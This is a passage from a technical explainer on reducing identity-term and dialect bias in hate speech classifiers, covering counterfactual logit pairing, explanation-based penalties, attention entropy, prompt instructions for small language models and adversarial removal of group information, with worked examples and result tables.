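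Swapped copies work indirectly, because the loss does not compare a text with its copy. After Garg and colleagues added copies to the Wikipedia comments, their classifier still scored "Some people are gay" at 0.82 and "Some people are straight" at 0.11.

### Penalising differences between swapped versions

Counterfactual logit pairing adds that comparison to the loss. The logit of a score f is g = ln(f / (1 − f)), which runs from minus to plus infinity. For each text, the loss is

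J(f(x), y) + λ · average over x′ in Φ(x) of |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where J is the ordinary classification loss, Φ(x) is the set of swapped versions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To save time, Garg and colleagues drew one random swap per text instead of averaging over all of them.

The original classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. These scores give logits of 3.89 and −3.89, so the pairing term is 7.78. "Some people are gay" is harmless, so its ordinary loss is −ln(1 − 0.98), or 3.91, and with λ = 1 the total is 11.69. A classifier trained with λ = 5 scored both sentences at 0.14, which makes the pairing term zero and the ordinary loss 0.15.

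With a penalty of λ = 1, the average gap between swapped versions of harmless real comments fell from 0.140 to 0.007, and AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But AUC covers all comments, few of which name a group. Among those that do, the classifiers with small counterfactual gaps passed more of the harmless comments and caught fewer of the toxic ones. A strong penalty (λ = 5) widened the recall gap between terms from 0.082 to 0.112, while narrowing the FPR gap from 0.084 to 0.041. A weak penalty (λ = 0.05) narrowed both, to 0.078 and 0.058, but left half of the counterfactual gap in place. The weak penalty looks like the better choice for most sites.

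The benefit hardly extended to terms outside the training list. For those, the gap fell from 0.091 to 0.076 at best.

### Penalising the weight on each term

Kennedy and colleagues train the classifier, without swaps, to give identity terms a contribution near zero. They use an explanation method to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction.

Their explanation method is called Sampling and Occlusion (SOC). Let s(x) be the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". To find the importance of a word w, a language model rewrites the words around it several times, and SOC compares the score of each variant with and without w:

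φ(w) = average over the variants of [s(x) − s(x without w)].

The loss adds the squared importance of every listed term in the text:

L = classification loss + α · Σ φ(w)².

Suppose a classifier gives "My Muslim neighbour bakes bread" an s of 2, which means an 88% probability of hate and a classification loss of 2.13, and that deleting "Muslim" from two variants, such as "A Muslim doctor bakes bread", lowers s by 3 and by 2. Then φ is the average drop, 2.5, and the penalty is 0.63 with α = 0.1 or 6.25 with α = 1. If training reduces φ to 0.5, the penalty with α = 1 falls to 0.25.

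SOC's rewriting matters for sentences such as "Muslims are vermin", where the hate comes from the combination of words. Simple occlusion (OC) deletes the identity word from the original sentence only, so it would penalise the classifier for recognising that combination. Most of SOC's rewritten versions don't contain "vermin", so SOC mainly penalises the weight the classifier gives "Muslims" by itself.

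Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility Report*. These are both teams' results on the Gab data:

| Training | F1 (Kennedy) | News wrongly flagged (Kennedy) | F1 (Purohit) | News wrongly flagged (Purohit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 | 22.2% | 60.1 | 29.5% |
| Terms deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% | 57.8 | 15.7% |
| OC penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 10.6% | 56.5 | 9.8% |
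| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 64.2 | 25.4% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% | – | – |

The last row is the strongest evidence for the method, because it matches deletion on the news articles and loses much less F1. Purohit and colleagues tested only the weaker SOC penalty on this dataset and found a small improvement on the news articles. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, they list Kennedy and colleagues' improvement as reproduced, but in their own results the share of news articles wrongly flagged rose from 8.1% to 9.1%, well within the variation between runs.

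Two other teams found that the SOC penalty lowered performance. In *Power of Explanations*, Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022) applied it to a different split of the Gab data, and F1 fell from 48.6 to 44.9. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) applied it to English tweets labelled for misogyny, and F1 fell from 70.2 to 60.5. The penalty reduces false positives in most of these tests, but it doesn't reliably preserve performance.

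### Doing without a word list

Attanasio and colleagues also showed how much the penalty's effect depends on its list of identity words. When they removed "woman" and "women" from the list, F1 dropped further, to 43.7, and the average subgroup AUC on template sentences fell from 0.78 to 0.69, below ordinary BERT's 0.71.

Their alternative uses attention, the mechanism by which BERT mixes information from other words into the vector for each word. Let aᵢⱼ be the share of attention that word i pays to word j, averaged over the parallel attention units in a layer and rescaled to sum to 1. The attention entropy of word i is

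Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ.

It is lowest when a word attends to a single word, often itself, and highest when it attends equally to all of them. The loss rewards high entropy:

L = classification loss − α · Σ over layers of (average Hᵢ in the layer).

Each word's vector then has to draw on more of the sentence, so no single word should decide the classification. On the English misogyny tweets, the subgroup AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.80, and F1 on real tweets rose from 70.2 to 70.8. On Italian tweets, F1 rose by about a point, but the subgroup AUC stayed below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

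On the third dataset, English tweets attacking many different groups, the new classifier ranked sentences better but flagged nearly all of them, so AUC alone isn't enough to judge it. The subgroup AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.74 and F1 on real tweets from 70.1 to 91.9. However, 88% of those tweets are hateful, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 93.8. On the templates, half of which are harmless, the reported figures imply that F1 for the harmless class fell from about 61 to 13.

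Cai and colleagues kept the SOC penalty and let the training process find the words:

1. Train normally for 1,000 steps. Every 50 steps, calculate for each word the false positive proportion, which is the number of harmless texts with the word that the classifier flags, divided by all texts with the word. If it exceeds 0.65 in at least seven of the last ten checks, calculate the word's SOC importance, and list the word if that exceeds 0.45.
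2. Train for 1,000 steps with the penalty λ · Σ |ŷ − y| · φ(w)², where ŷ is the score. The factor |ŷ − y| directs the penalty at texts that the classifier gets wrong.
3. Train for another 1,000 steps without the penalty.

The first check takes little compute and leaves about 0.2% of the vocabulary for the slow explanation method. The second removes words that merely occur alongside a problem word.

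The search found 12 of Kennedy and colleagues' 25 terms, along with others that they had overlooked, such as "immigrant" and "african". It also picked up "nazi", "terrorist" and "fucking". It missed "homosexual" and "transgender", which mostly occurred in posts that the classifier was right to flag. This is a weakness of the measure, since a word can't pass 0.65 unless at least 65% of the texts containing it are harmless. The search could never have found "gay" in the Wikipedia comments, where most comments containing the word are toxic. Missing these words may matter less in practice, because BERT gives related words similar vectors. Even for terms missing from the list, importance fell by more than half.

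Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.1%, though a classifier that flagged nothing would have reached 90.4%. F1 barely changed, from 48.6 to 48.0, and recall fell from 59.2% to 52.5%. In a test set of 2,755 posts, this means the classifier flagged about 50 fewer harmless posts and missed 18 more hateful ones.

### When the identity term matters

All of these methods can go wrong on asymmetric counterfactuals, where the two versions of a sentence should get different scores. "Black power" and "white power" differ by one word, but "white power" is a white supremacist slogan. If a developer changes "black" to "white" in a harmless comment containing "black power" and labels the copy harmless too, the classifier learns to treat "white power" as harmless.

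Garg and colleagues checked how often this problem explained their classifier's mistakes. With λ = 5, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these, about a third, were toxic because of the particular group they named. The classifier missed the other 56 for some other reason.

Limiting the penalty to harmless comments, where fewer identity-term swaps change the meaning, made little difference. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Training had made the vectors for different identity terms nearly identical, so the classifier could barely tell the groups apart in either harmless or toxic comments.

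Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, select the swaps instead. Their example is a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. With "Hispanics" in place of "Mexicans" it is still an attack, but with "women" it makes no sense. They have GPT-2, an early language model, calculate the probability of each version and keep only the swaps that are at least as probable as the original. The table gives F1 and the standard deviation of the FPR across terms, measured on harmless New York Times sentences:

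| Training | F1, Gab | FPR spread, Gab | F1, Stormfront | FPR spread, Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3 | 6.6 | 78.5 | 11.5 |
| Terms masked | 71.2 | 2.5 | 70.9 | 8.3 |
| Pairing, harmless texts only | 70.0 | 7.7 | 77.6 | 5.0 |
| Pairing with random words | 66.5 | 2.7 | 80.6 | 1.6 |
| Pairing, probable swaps only | 73.3 | 2.4 | 82.0 | 2.0 |

Selecting the swaps avoided any loss in F1. On Stormfront, though, replacing identity terms with random words did almost as well, so the selection can't explain much of the gain there. The filter is also only a rough measure of how well a swap preserves a post's meaning. When three of the researchers chose the better of two swaps by that standard, they agreed with the filter 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

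The method also seems unlikely to protect groups from attacks specific to them. With the Gab-trained classifier, the average difference in logits between groups on stereotyped sentences fell from 2.22 to 0.75. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the scores for these sentences are supposed to depend on which group is named. The spread in recall between terms barely changed.

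Reclaimed slurs pose the reverse problem, since the word looks hateful and only the context shows that it isn't. Kennedy and colleagues' list contains no slurs, and their penalty made slurs more important to the classifier. When words were ranked by importance, "muslim" fell 1,855 places and a slur for gay men rose 35, to second. A classifier trained this way may therefore be more likely to flag gay people who use the word about themselves. Adding slurs to the list would help those speakers but make real attacks harder to catch.

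Attention entropy applies to every word, so it can reduce the weight of slurs without a word list. Attanasio and colleagues give examples of harmless tweets that only their version classified correctly, including one whose author jokingly calls herself a "sk\*nk". They chose these tweets to illustrate its successes, so the examples don't show how often it classifies such tweets correctly.

### A comparison across methods and models

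In September 2025, Wang and colleagues compared many of these methods. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, and prompted three language models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The test comments came from Civil Comments and Jigsaw's competition data, and mentioned Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. The two datasets share a source, so similar results on both are weak evidence about other platforms. The researchers left out comments with slurs.

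The results below are for BERT on race in the Civil Comments dataset. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and causal debiasing looks for patterns that hold whichever group a text mentions. The gaps and individual unfairness are in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy | FPR gap | FNR gap | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.4% | 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.17 |
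| Groups balanced | 79.3% | 0.3 | 10.5 | 3.79 |
| Groups and labels balanced | 78.0% | 2.4 | 10.6 | 4.43 |
| Swapped copies | 76.8% | 5.9 | 18.5 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 78.5% | 0.8 | 10.8 | 3.43 |
| Attention entropy | 79.2% | 1.0 | 11.7 | 2.95 |
| Causal debiasing | 78.8% | 3.9 | 8.0 | 3.83 |

No method improved every measure for race, gender or religion. Swapped copies lowered individual unfairness for every fine-tuned model, kind of bias and dataset, but they nearly doubled the FNR gap on race. Attention entropy did much worse than in its inventors' tests. On Civil Comments, it lowered individual unfairness in at most two of twelve comparisons.

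Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in explanations. They compared 16 variants of methods that assign each word an importance based on attention, gradients (how sensitive the score is to small changes in a word's vector), deleting words, or tracing the score back through the network. They investigated three uses of these explanations.

The first was to detect biased predictions. They correlated the importance of the identity terms in a comment with the change in score when they swapped the group. For BERT on race, the correlation was 0.62 for occlusion scores and 0.66 for their absolute values, but only 0.06 for some gradient methods. For Qwen3-4B, the best variants reached 0.32. Asking a language model to judge was less reliable. Qwen3-4B labeled only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions biased, and those had lower individual unfairness than the rest. In a small study with 48 comments,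 people's ratings of bias correlated at 0.43 with individual unfairness when they saw absolute occlusion scores, and at about zero when they saw scores from one of the gradient methods.

Explanations failed at the second use, choosing the fairest of several models. Measuring individual unfairness on a few hundred validation comments worked better and usually took less computation.

The third use of explanations was in training, where the researchers added a penalty like Kennedy and colleagues' but based it on other explanation methods. This consistently reduced the FNR gap, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. When BERT was trained with a gradient-based penalty to reduce racial bias, the FNR gap fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. The same penalty widened the FPR gap from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even with settings chosen for that measure. Because the researchers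 chose settings separately for each measure, a single classifier may not achieve all the reported improvements. Attention and one gradient method gave the best balance overall.

The penalty worked almost as well for gender when its list contained only five pronouns instead of 222 words per gender. Combining the penalty with swapped copies cut individual unfairness on race to 0.001, compared with 0.55 for the copies alone. But Wang and colleagues report only this measure for the combinations, and a classifier that gave every text the same output would score zero on it.

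The prompted language models were less accurate than BERT, with Qwen3-4B reaching 69.6% on race. The most dependable remedy was adding one sentence to the prompt that told the model not to rely on stereotypes or biases. This lowered individual unfairness for all three models, on every kind of bias and in both datasets, and raised accuracy. These are the results for religion in Civil Comments, without and with the instruction. With three religions, the disparity is the sum of each group's distance from the average rate.

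| Model | Accuracy | FPR disparity | FNR disparity | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.3% → 78.1% | 36.8 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 4.2 | 3.83 → 1.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.5% → 80.5% | 21.1 → 4.7 | 5.2 → 5.1 | 3.32 → 1.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.3% → 73.9% | 42.1 → 28.6 | 3.0 → 7.5 | 4.74 → 3.15 |

Other prompts had less consistent effects. Adding labelled examples lowered individual unfairness for Llama but raised it for both Qwen models. Asking the model to imagine a world without bias raised individual unfairness on race and gender for Llama and Qwen3-4B. All three are small models from 2024 and 2025, and the newer models that Wang and Song tested in 2026 over-flag identity terms much less.

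The instruction could also make the rate of missed attacks more uneven between groups. On the competition data, Llama's FNR disparity between religions rose from 8.3 to 36.4 points and Qwen3-4B's from 5.9 to 26.7, although the test set is small. This is probably because both models became less likely to flag comments about religion, including some that were attacks.

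## Adversarial training against group information

Penalties on identity words do little to reduce dialect bias, because AAE differs from other English in spelling, grammar and vocabulary, which no short word list can capture. Adversarial training doesn't require such a list. One classifier learns to detect hate speech while a second, the adversary, learns to predict the subgroup from the same representation, and training adjusts that representation to make the adversary fail. The aim is to keep the hate speech classifier from treating AAE tweets differently by removing the information that distinguishes them from other tweets.

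The developer needs subgroup labels for at least some training texts. For dialect, these usually come from the automatic detector. After training, the developer discards the adversary, so the finished classifier needs no subgroup labels and runs as fast as an ordinary one.

### Two ways to train the three parts

The encoder E turns a text x into a representation E(x). The classifier C uses E(x) to predict the label y, and the adversary D uses it to predict the subgroup z. L is the cross-entropy loss, −ln of the probability that C or D gives to the correct answer.

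Gradient reversal trains all three parts at once. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, used it as follows:

1. Run a batch of texts through the encoder, and have the classifier and the adversary make their predictions.
2. Adjust the classifier to lower its own loss, and the adversary to lower its own.
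3. Adjust the encoder to lower the classifier's loss but raise the adversary's. A layer between the encoder and the adversary does this. It passes the representation on unchanged, but multiplies the correction that comes back from the adversary by −λ.

The objective is

min over E and C, max over D, of L(C(E(x)), y) − λ · L(D(E(x)), z),

averaged over the texts. A larger λ puts more emphasis on hiding the subgroup.

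Suppose the adversary gives the correct dialect a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.11. If the encoder lowers that probability to 50%, the adversary's loss rises to 0.69 and, with λ = 1, the encoder's total loss falls by almost 0.6. If the probability drops further to 10%, the encoder's total loss falls by another 1.6. Gradient reversal therefore rewards the encoder for making the adversary confidently wrong, which is different from removing the dialect information.

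The alternative is to train in alternating rounds, as Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) did in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*:

1. Train the encoder and classifier on the hate speech labels in the ordinary way.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and train the adversary to minimise L(D(E(x)), z).
3. Hold the adversary fixed and train the encoder and classifier to minimise α · L(C(E(x)), y) + (1 − α) · L(D(E(x)), 0.5).
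4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for ten rounds.

The target of 0.5 in step 3 means that the adversary should give both dialects equal probability. If q is its probability for AAE, the second loss is −½ [ln q + ln(1 − q)]. This is lowest, at 0.69, when q is 0.5, and equals 1.20 whether q is 0.9 or 0.1, so the encoder can't reduce the loss by making the adversary confidently wrong rather than confidently right. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which gives the second loss 19 times the weight of the first. With a large α the classifier overfitted, and with an α near zero it hardly learned to detect hate speech.

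### What the adversary sees decides the criterion

If the representation contains no information about the subgroup, the prediction calculated from it doesn't either. The classifier then flags the same share of texts in every subgroup, which is demographic parity. An adversary can also use the classifier's score alone, as in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018). This also leads to demographic parity, but the representation may still contain information about the subgroup as long as the score doesn't reveal it.

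Demographic parity is the wrong goal when base rates differ, and there are two ways to change it. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell give the adversary the true label along with the score. Beutel and colleagues instead choose which texts the adversary trains on. These are the criteria that hold if the adversary gains nothing from what it sees:

| Adversary sees | Trained on | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | all texts | demographic parity |
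| Representation | harmless texts only | equal FPRs |
| Representation and true label | all texts | equalized odds |
| Score | all texts | demographic parity |
| Score and true label | all texts | equalized odds |

The invented classifier from earlier flags 500 of 1,000 texts about group A and 100 of 1,000 about group B. An adversary given only the flags can predict the group with 70% accuracy by choosing A for flagged texts and B for the rest. A perfect classifier would flag the same number of texts about each group, so training against this adversary would penalise it just as much.

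An adversary that also receives the true labels can't infer the group from a flag on a hateful text, because the classifier flags 80% of hateful texts in both groups. On a harmless text, a flag raises the probability that the text is about group A from 36% to 83%. The penalty now applies only to the unequal false positive rates, and a perfect classifier would not incur it.

The general proof uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty. An optimal adversary that sees only the score ŷ has an average loss of H(z | ŷ), the uncertainty about the subgroup z given the score. If this loss is no lower than H(z), the uncertainty without the score, then ŷ and z must be independent. If the adversary also sees the true label y, the same argument compares H(z | ŷ, y) with H(z | y) and gives equalized odds. The proof assumes that the adversary is optimal and that training converges. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell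 also prove a result about where training converges, but concede that most neural networks don't meet its conditions.

The version with true labels was tested on census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for men and women became nearly equal, largely because the lower rates rose. The FPR rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men, while the FNR stayed at about 45% for women and rose from 36.7% to 43.5% for men.

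Beutel and colleagues also used census data, with an adversary that took the model's internal representation as input. Training the adversary only on high earners did most to equalise results between men and women in that group, and the same held for low earners, as the theory predicts. Training it on equal numbers of men and women narrowed the gaps much more than training it on the dataset's own mix, and results varied less between runs, but accuracy also fell more. Even 500 examples labelled by sex, 1.5% of the training data, had a clear effect, which is encouraging for hate speech detection, where reliable subgroup labels are scarce.

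### Dialect in the Founta and Davidson tweets

Xia and colleagues applied alternating training rounds to AAE. Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that processes text word by word. Their adversary received the representations of all tweets, so the training encouraged demographic parity. They counted a tweet as AAE if the dialect detector gave it at least an 80% probability of being AAE.

They measured false flags on AAE tweets that annotators had labelled harmless, and on 20,000 further tweets associated with African American users, which they assumed were all harmless. As a rough check of that assumption, they searched for twenty words from Hatebase and found them in about 2% of these further tweets, compared with about 20% in the hate speech datasets.

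| Measure | Founta, standard | Founta, adversarial | Davidson, standard | Davidson, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 80.3% | 91.9% | 90.7% |
| AAE test tweets wrongly called offensive | 20.9% | 17.7% | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| AAE test tweets wrongly called hateful | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Further tweets called offensive | 16.4% | 14.3% | 23.7% | 24.3% |
| Further tweets called hateful | 5.0% | 4.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

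Macro F1 rose from 66.2 to 66.8 on one dataset and from 75.2 to 76.1 on the other. One tweet that only the adversarially trained classifier passed began "I am hungry and I am dirty as hell bruh".

On the Founta data, the method removed about a sixth of the false "offensive" flags and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On the Davidson data it failed, and the FPR rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set toxic, which left only 49 on which the FPR could improve. The rise therefore amounts to about two tweets. But the small number of tweets can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier did no better on the 20,000 further tweets. The training data also contained almost no harmless AAE tweets, so the classifier had little chance of learning what they look like, whatever the adversary did.

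For the Founta dataset, Xia and colleagues report false flags only for AAE, so readers can't tell whether the false-flag rates for the two dialects moved closer together or the classifier flagged less text overall.

The representation also kept most of its information about dialect. During training, the adversary's accuracy at predicting dialect dropped by at most ten points on one dataset and five on the other. Hate speech accuracy collapsed after six epochs (passes through the data) on the Davidson tweets and after eight on the Founta tweets. Dialect and toxicity are so closely linked in these labels that removing information about dialect makes toxicity harder to detect.

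### Equal label shares in both dialects

Iftimie and Zinn (2020) tried both training methods on a larger encoder in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, which they wrote in December 2020 and posted in January 2025. They used the Founta tweets with all four original labels and discarded white-aligned tweets until the two dialects were equally common in the training set.

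In their first training set, each dialect kept its own mix of labels, with more "abusive" tweets in AAE and more "normal" ones in white-aligned English. In the second, they discarded white-aligned tweets so that both dialects had the same mix. The table gives the share of each dialect's test tweets that wrongly received each label. The paper calls these figures false positive rates, but in its two-label version, these figures and the accuracy add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all tweets, not just of harmless ones.

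| Label mix | Training | Accuracy | AAE, "abusive" | AAE, "hateful" | White-aligned, "abusive" | White-aligned, "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Standard | 80.1% | 8.9% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| | Alternating | 81.4% | 8.7% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| | Reversal | 80.8% | 8.9% | 1.9% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Equal | Standard | 77.7% | 10.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| | Alternating | 77.0% | 8.6% | 4.4% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
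| | Reversal | 74.9% | 8.6% | 3.4% | 5.9% | 3.0% |

When the mix of labels differed between dialects, both methods cut the adversary's accuracy from 83% to about 25%, yet the gap between dialects in false "abusive" labels stayed at four to five points. When the mix was the same, that gap shrank from 5.8 points to 3.9 under one method and 2.7 under the other. Iftimie and Zinn also add up the gaps between dialects in the share of tweets called abusive, recall for abusive tweets, and recall for normal tweets. This sum barely changed from 0.305 with different mixes, but fell from 0.307 to about 0.25 under both methods with equal mixes.

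The label mix probably matters because of the choice of adversary. The adversary received the representations of all tweets, so it pushed the classifier towards demographic parity. If a larger share of one dialect's tweets is labelled abusive, any representation that is useful for detecting abuse also contains information about dialect. The classifier can be accurate without encoding dialect once both dialects have the same label mix.

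The improvement is smaller than it looks because equalising the labels had first raised false "abusive" labels on AAE from 8.9% to 10.7%. The whole procedure lowered them only from 8.9% to 8.6%, while accuracy fell by three to five points. False "hateful" labels on AAE rose from 1.5% to 4.4% and 3.4%, which suggests that many tweets moved from one wrong label to another.

A second experiment supports that suspicion. When Iftimie and Zinn merged "abusive" with "hateful" and "normal" with "spam", the classifier wrongly flagged 6.2% of AAE tweets under standard training, 6.5% with alternating rounds and 6.1% with reversal. They attribute the lack of improvement partly to the easier task, on which the standard classifier already did well.

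### An adversary that is wrong too often

A representation is free of dialect information only if no classifier can use it to predict dialect better than chance. If an adversary is reliably wrong, with an accuracy of 25% on two dialects, the information is still there, because reversing the adversary's answers gives 75% accuracy.

Chance is not 50% here either, because the test set has far more white-aligned than AAE tweets. Calling every tweet white-aligned would be 82.8% accurate. The better measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares recognised in each dialect, which is 50% for any constant answer. The table gives both for the adversaries in Iftimie and Zinn's four-label experiments:

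| Label mix | Training | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy, answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Standard | 83.0% | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| | Alternating | 26.6% | 28.3% | 71.7% |
| | Reversal | 24.6% | 25.7% | 74.3% |
| Equal | Standard | 73.5% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| | Alternating | 18.5% | 47.1% | 52.9% |
| | Reversal | 30.2% | 28.1% | 71.9% |

An adversary gets the 83% in the first row by labelling nearly everything white-aligned, though Iftimie and Zinn present it as evidence that the standard classifier's representation reveals dialect. After gradient reversal, the supposedly beaten adversary does about as well on the equalised data as the untreated one if its answers are flipped. Dialect was therefore still easy to predict from the representation, which may be another reason the gaps barely changed.

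Only the alternating method on equalised data produced an adversary whose predictions carried almost no information about dialect. That adversary labelled about 95% of tweets as AAE. This doesn't prove that all dialect information has been removed, since a different classifier might still detect it.

### Recovering the group with a fresh probe

The proper test for remaining group information is to freeze the encoder after training and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the subgroup from the encoder's representations. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) did this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* with a classifier that predicted the sentiment of tweets. They derived the sentiment labels from emojis, which they then removed from the tweets. Half of the tweets were in African American English (AAE) and half in standard American English.

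After 50 epochs of gradient reversal, the adversary predicted dialect with 49.0% accuracy, apparently no better than chance. A probe with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same data, reached 56.0%, and on 166,000 new tweets from the same source it reached 59.7%. A probe reached 64.5% when the classifier was trained without an adversary, so adversarial training had removed some of the dialect information, but much less than the adversary's accuracy suggested. When the classifier's task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, the probe still recovered the dialect 63.1% of the time after adversarial training.

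An adversary can miss group information that a probe finds because the adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing. The encoder only has to defeat that one adversary, while the probe trains on a fixed representation. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the simplest explanation, that the encoder had memorised how to hide the dialect of its training tweets, because probes succeeded on those tweets too. The tweets that probes consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than the others, perhaps because rare words appear too seldom in training for the adversary to have much effect on them.

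Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, later questioned part of this evidence in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They repeated the experiments for age and gender, then tested the probes on text from other sources. On the original Twitter data, a probe predicted age with 67.9% accuracy without an adversary and 53.5% with one. On hotel reviews and other social media posts, both figures were close to 50%. The probes had apparently learned quirks of one collection of tweets, which would not bias the classifier's decisions on new text. However, the age probe reached 55.1% on blogs after adversarial training.

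Barrett and colleagues did not test dialect. Their objection is probably weaker there, because dialect is much easier to detect in a tweet than the author's age or gender. Elazar and Goldberg's networks predicted dialect directly from the text with 83.9% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age. Testing probes on a second source of text is still good advice for dialect.

### Several adversaries

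Several adversaries might find information that a single one overlooks. Elazar and Goldberg trained the encoder against several at once, each starting from different random numbers. On the sentiment task, the probe's accuracy was 56.0% with one adversary, 57.4% with two, and 54.8% with five. Larger adversaries and a higher λ did not help on this task, though they sometimes did for age and gender. Xia and colleagues found that several adversaries removed more dialect information than one but did not lower the FPR or raise accuracy.

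Adversaries that start from different random numbers may still end up relying on the same features. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, therefore added a penalty on overlap. Each adversary j first turns the representation into a vector of its own, and over a batch these vectors form a matrix Mⱼ. The penalty is

μ · Σ over pairs i ≠ j of ‖Mᵢᵀ Mⱼ‖²,

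which is zero when the adversaries pick up unrelated features. They tested it on tweet sentiment with a deliberately skewed training set, in which 80% of AAE tweets were happy and 80% of the others sad. The test set was balanced. The TPR and TNR gaps are the differences between dialects in the shares of positive and negative tweets classified correctly. The last two columns give a probe's accuracy in predicting the dialect.

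| Training | Accuracy | TPR gap | TNR gap | Probe on representation | Probe on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three with penalty | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The gaps shrank a great deal, though the probe could still read the dialect from the representation almost as well as before. The classifier had mostly stopped using this information. Iftimie and Zinn saw the reverse, as their adversary failed but the gaps remained. The adversary's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to fairness in either direction, so developers should measure the error rates directly.

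Accuracy rose here because the test set was balanced, so the link between dialect and sentiment that helped in training was misleading in the test. Hate speech test sets usually share the training data's skew, so accuracy is less likely to rise on them.

### Unstable training

Adversarial training is difficult because it trains two sets of parameters with opposing objectives. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell call the method "hard to get right and often touchy", since wrong settings quickly made it diverge. Their first attempts often ended closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. It helped to strengthen the adversary's influence gradually while reducing the size of the training steps. In Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment experiments, the main classifier stayed at 50% with λ = 5, no better than guessing, and with ten adversaries they could not train it at all. *BLIND* (2022), which proposes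 a method that needs no demographic labels, describes adversarial training as "highly unstable and impractical" for its own tasks.

In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) measured the problem on the same kind of sentiment data. For each method, they chose the fairest setting that lost no more than 5% of accuracy on the validation data, and trained with it five times. "±" marks the standard deviation between runs, and the gap combines the differences between dialects for both sentiments.

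| Training | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3% ± 0.5 | 38.8 ± 1.4 |
| One adversary | 68.1% ± 10.1 | 7.1 ± 4.1 |
| One adversary, given the true label | 70.3% ± 0.5 | 4.8 ± 1.2 |
| Diverse adversaries | 71.9% ± 0.5 | 5.3 ± 1.4 |
| Diverse adversaries, given the true label | 72.4% ± 1.0 | 4.1 ± 1.6 |
| FairBatch | 74.2% ± 0.6 | 9.5 ± 1.4 |

Giving the adversary the true label matches equalized odds better and also made training much steadier. Even so, when the researchers allowed a 10% loss of accuracy in exchange for more fairness, the diverse adversaries with true labels still varied by 9.2 points between runs. FairBatch has no adversary and instead changes how often it draws examples from each group during training. It left a larger gap but was the most accurate method, so a developer who wants something dependable might reasonably start with it.

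This variation also weakens the evidence on hate speech. Neither Xia and colleagues nor Iftimie and Zinn report how much their results vary between runs, and most of the changes they found are at most three or four points.

### Newer and larger models

Researchers have continued to study adversarial training for hate speech with small models. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (October 2026), Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert trained RoBERTa on HateXplain with gradient reversal (λ = 0.5) against an adversary that predicted which group a post targeted. The model also learned to mark the words that annotators had highlighted as the reason for their label. Its accuracy was 8.9 points higher than ordinary BERT's and its macro F1 was 6.8 points higher, but much of that gain may come from the stronger base model and the highlighted words.

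The fairness measure assesses the model's explanations by comparing the words that mattered most to the model with those the annotators highlighted. It takes the largest difference in this agreement between any two groups. A stronger adversary reduced the difference and slightly lowered macro F1, but this doesn't show that error rates became more equal.

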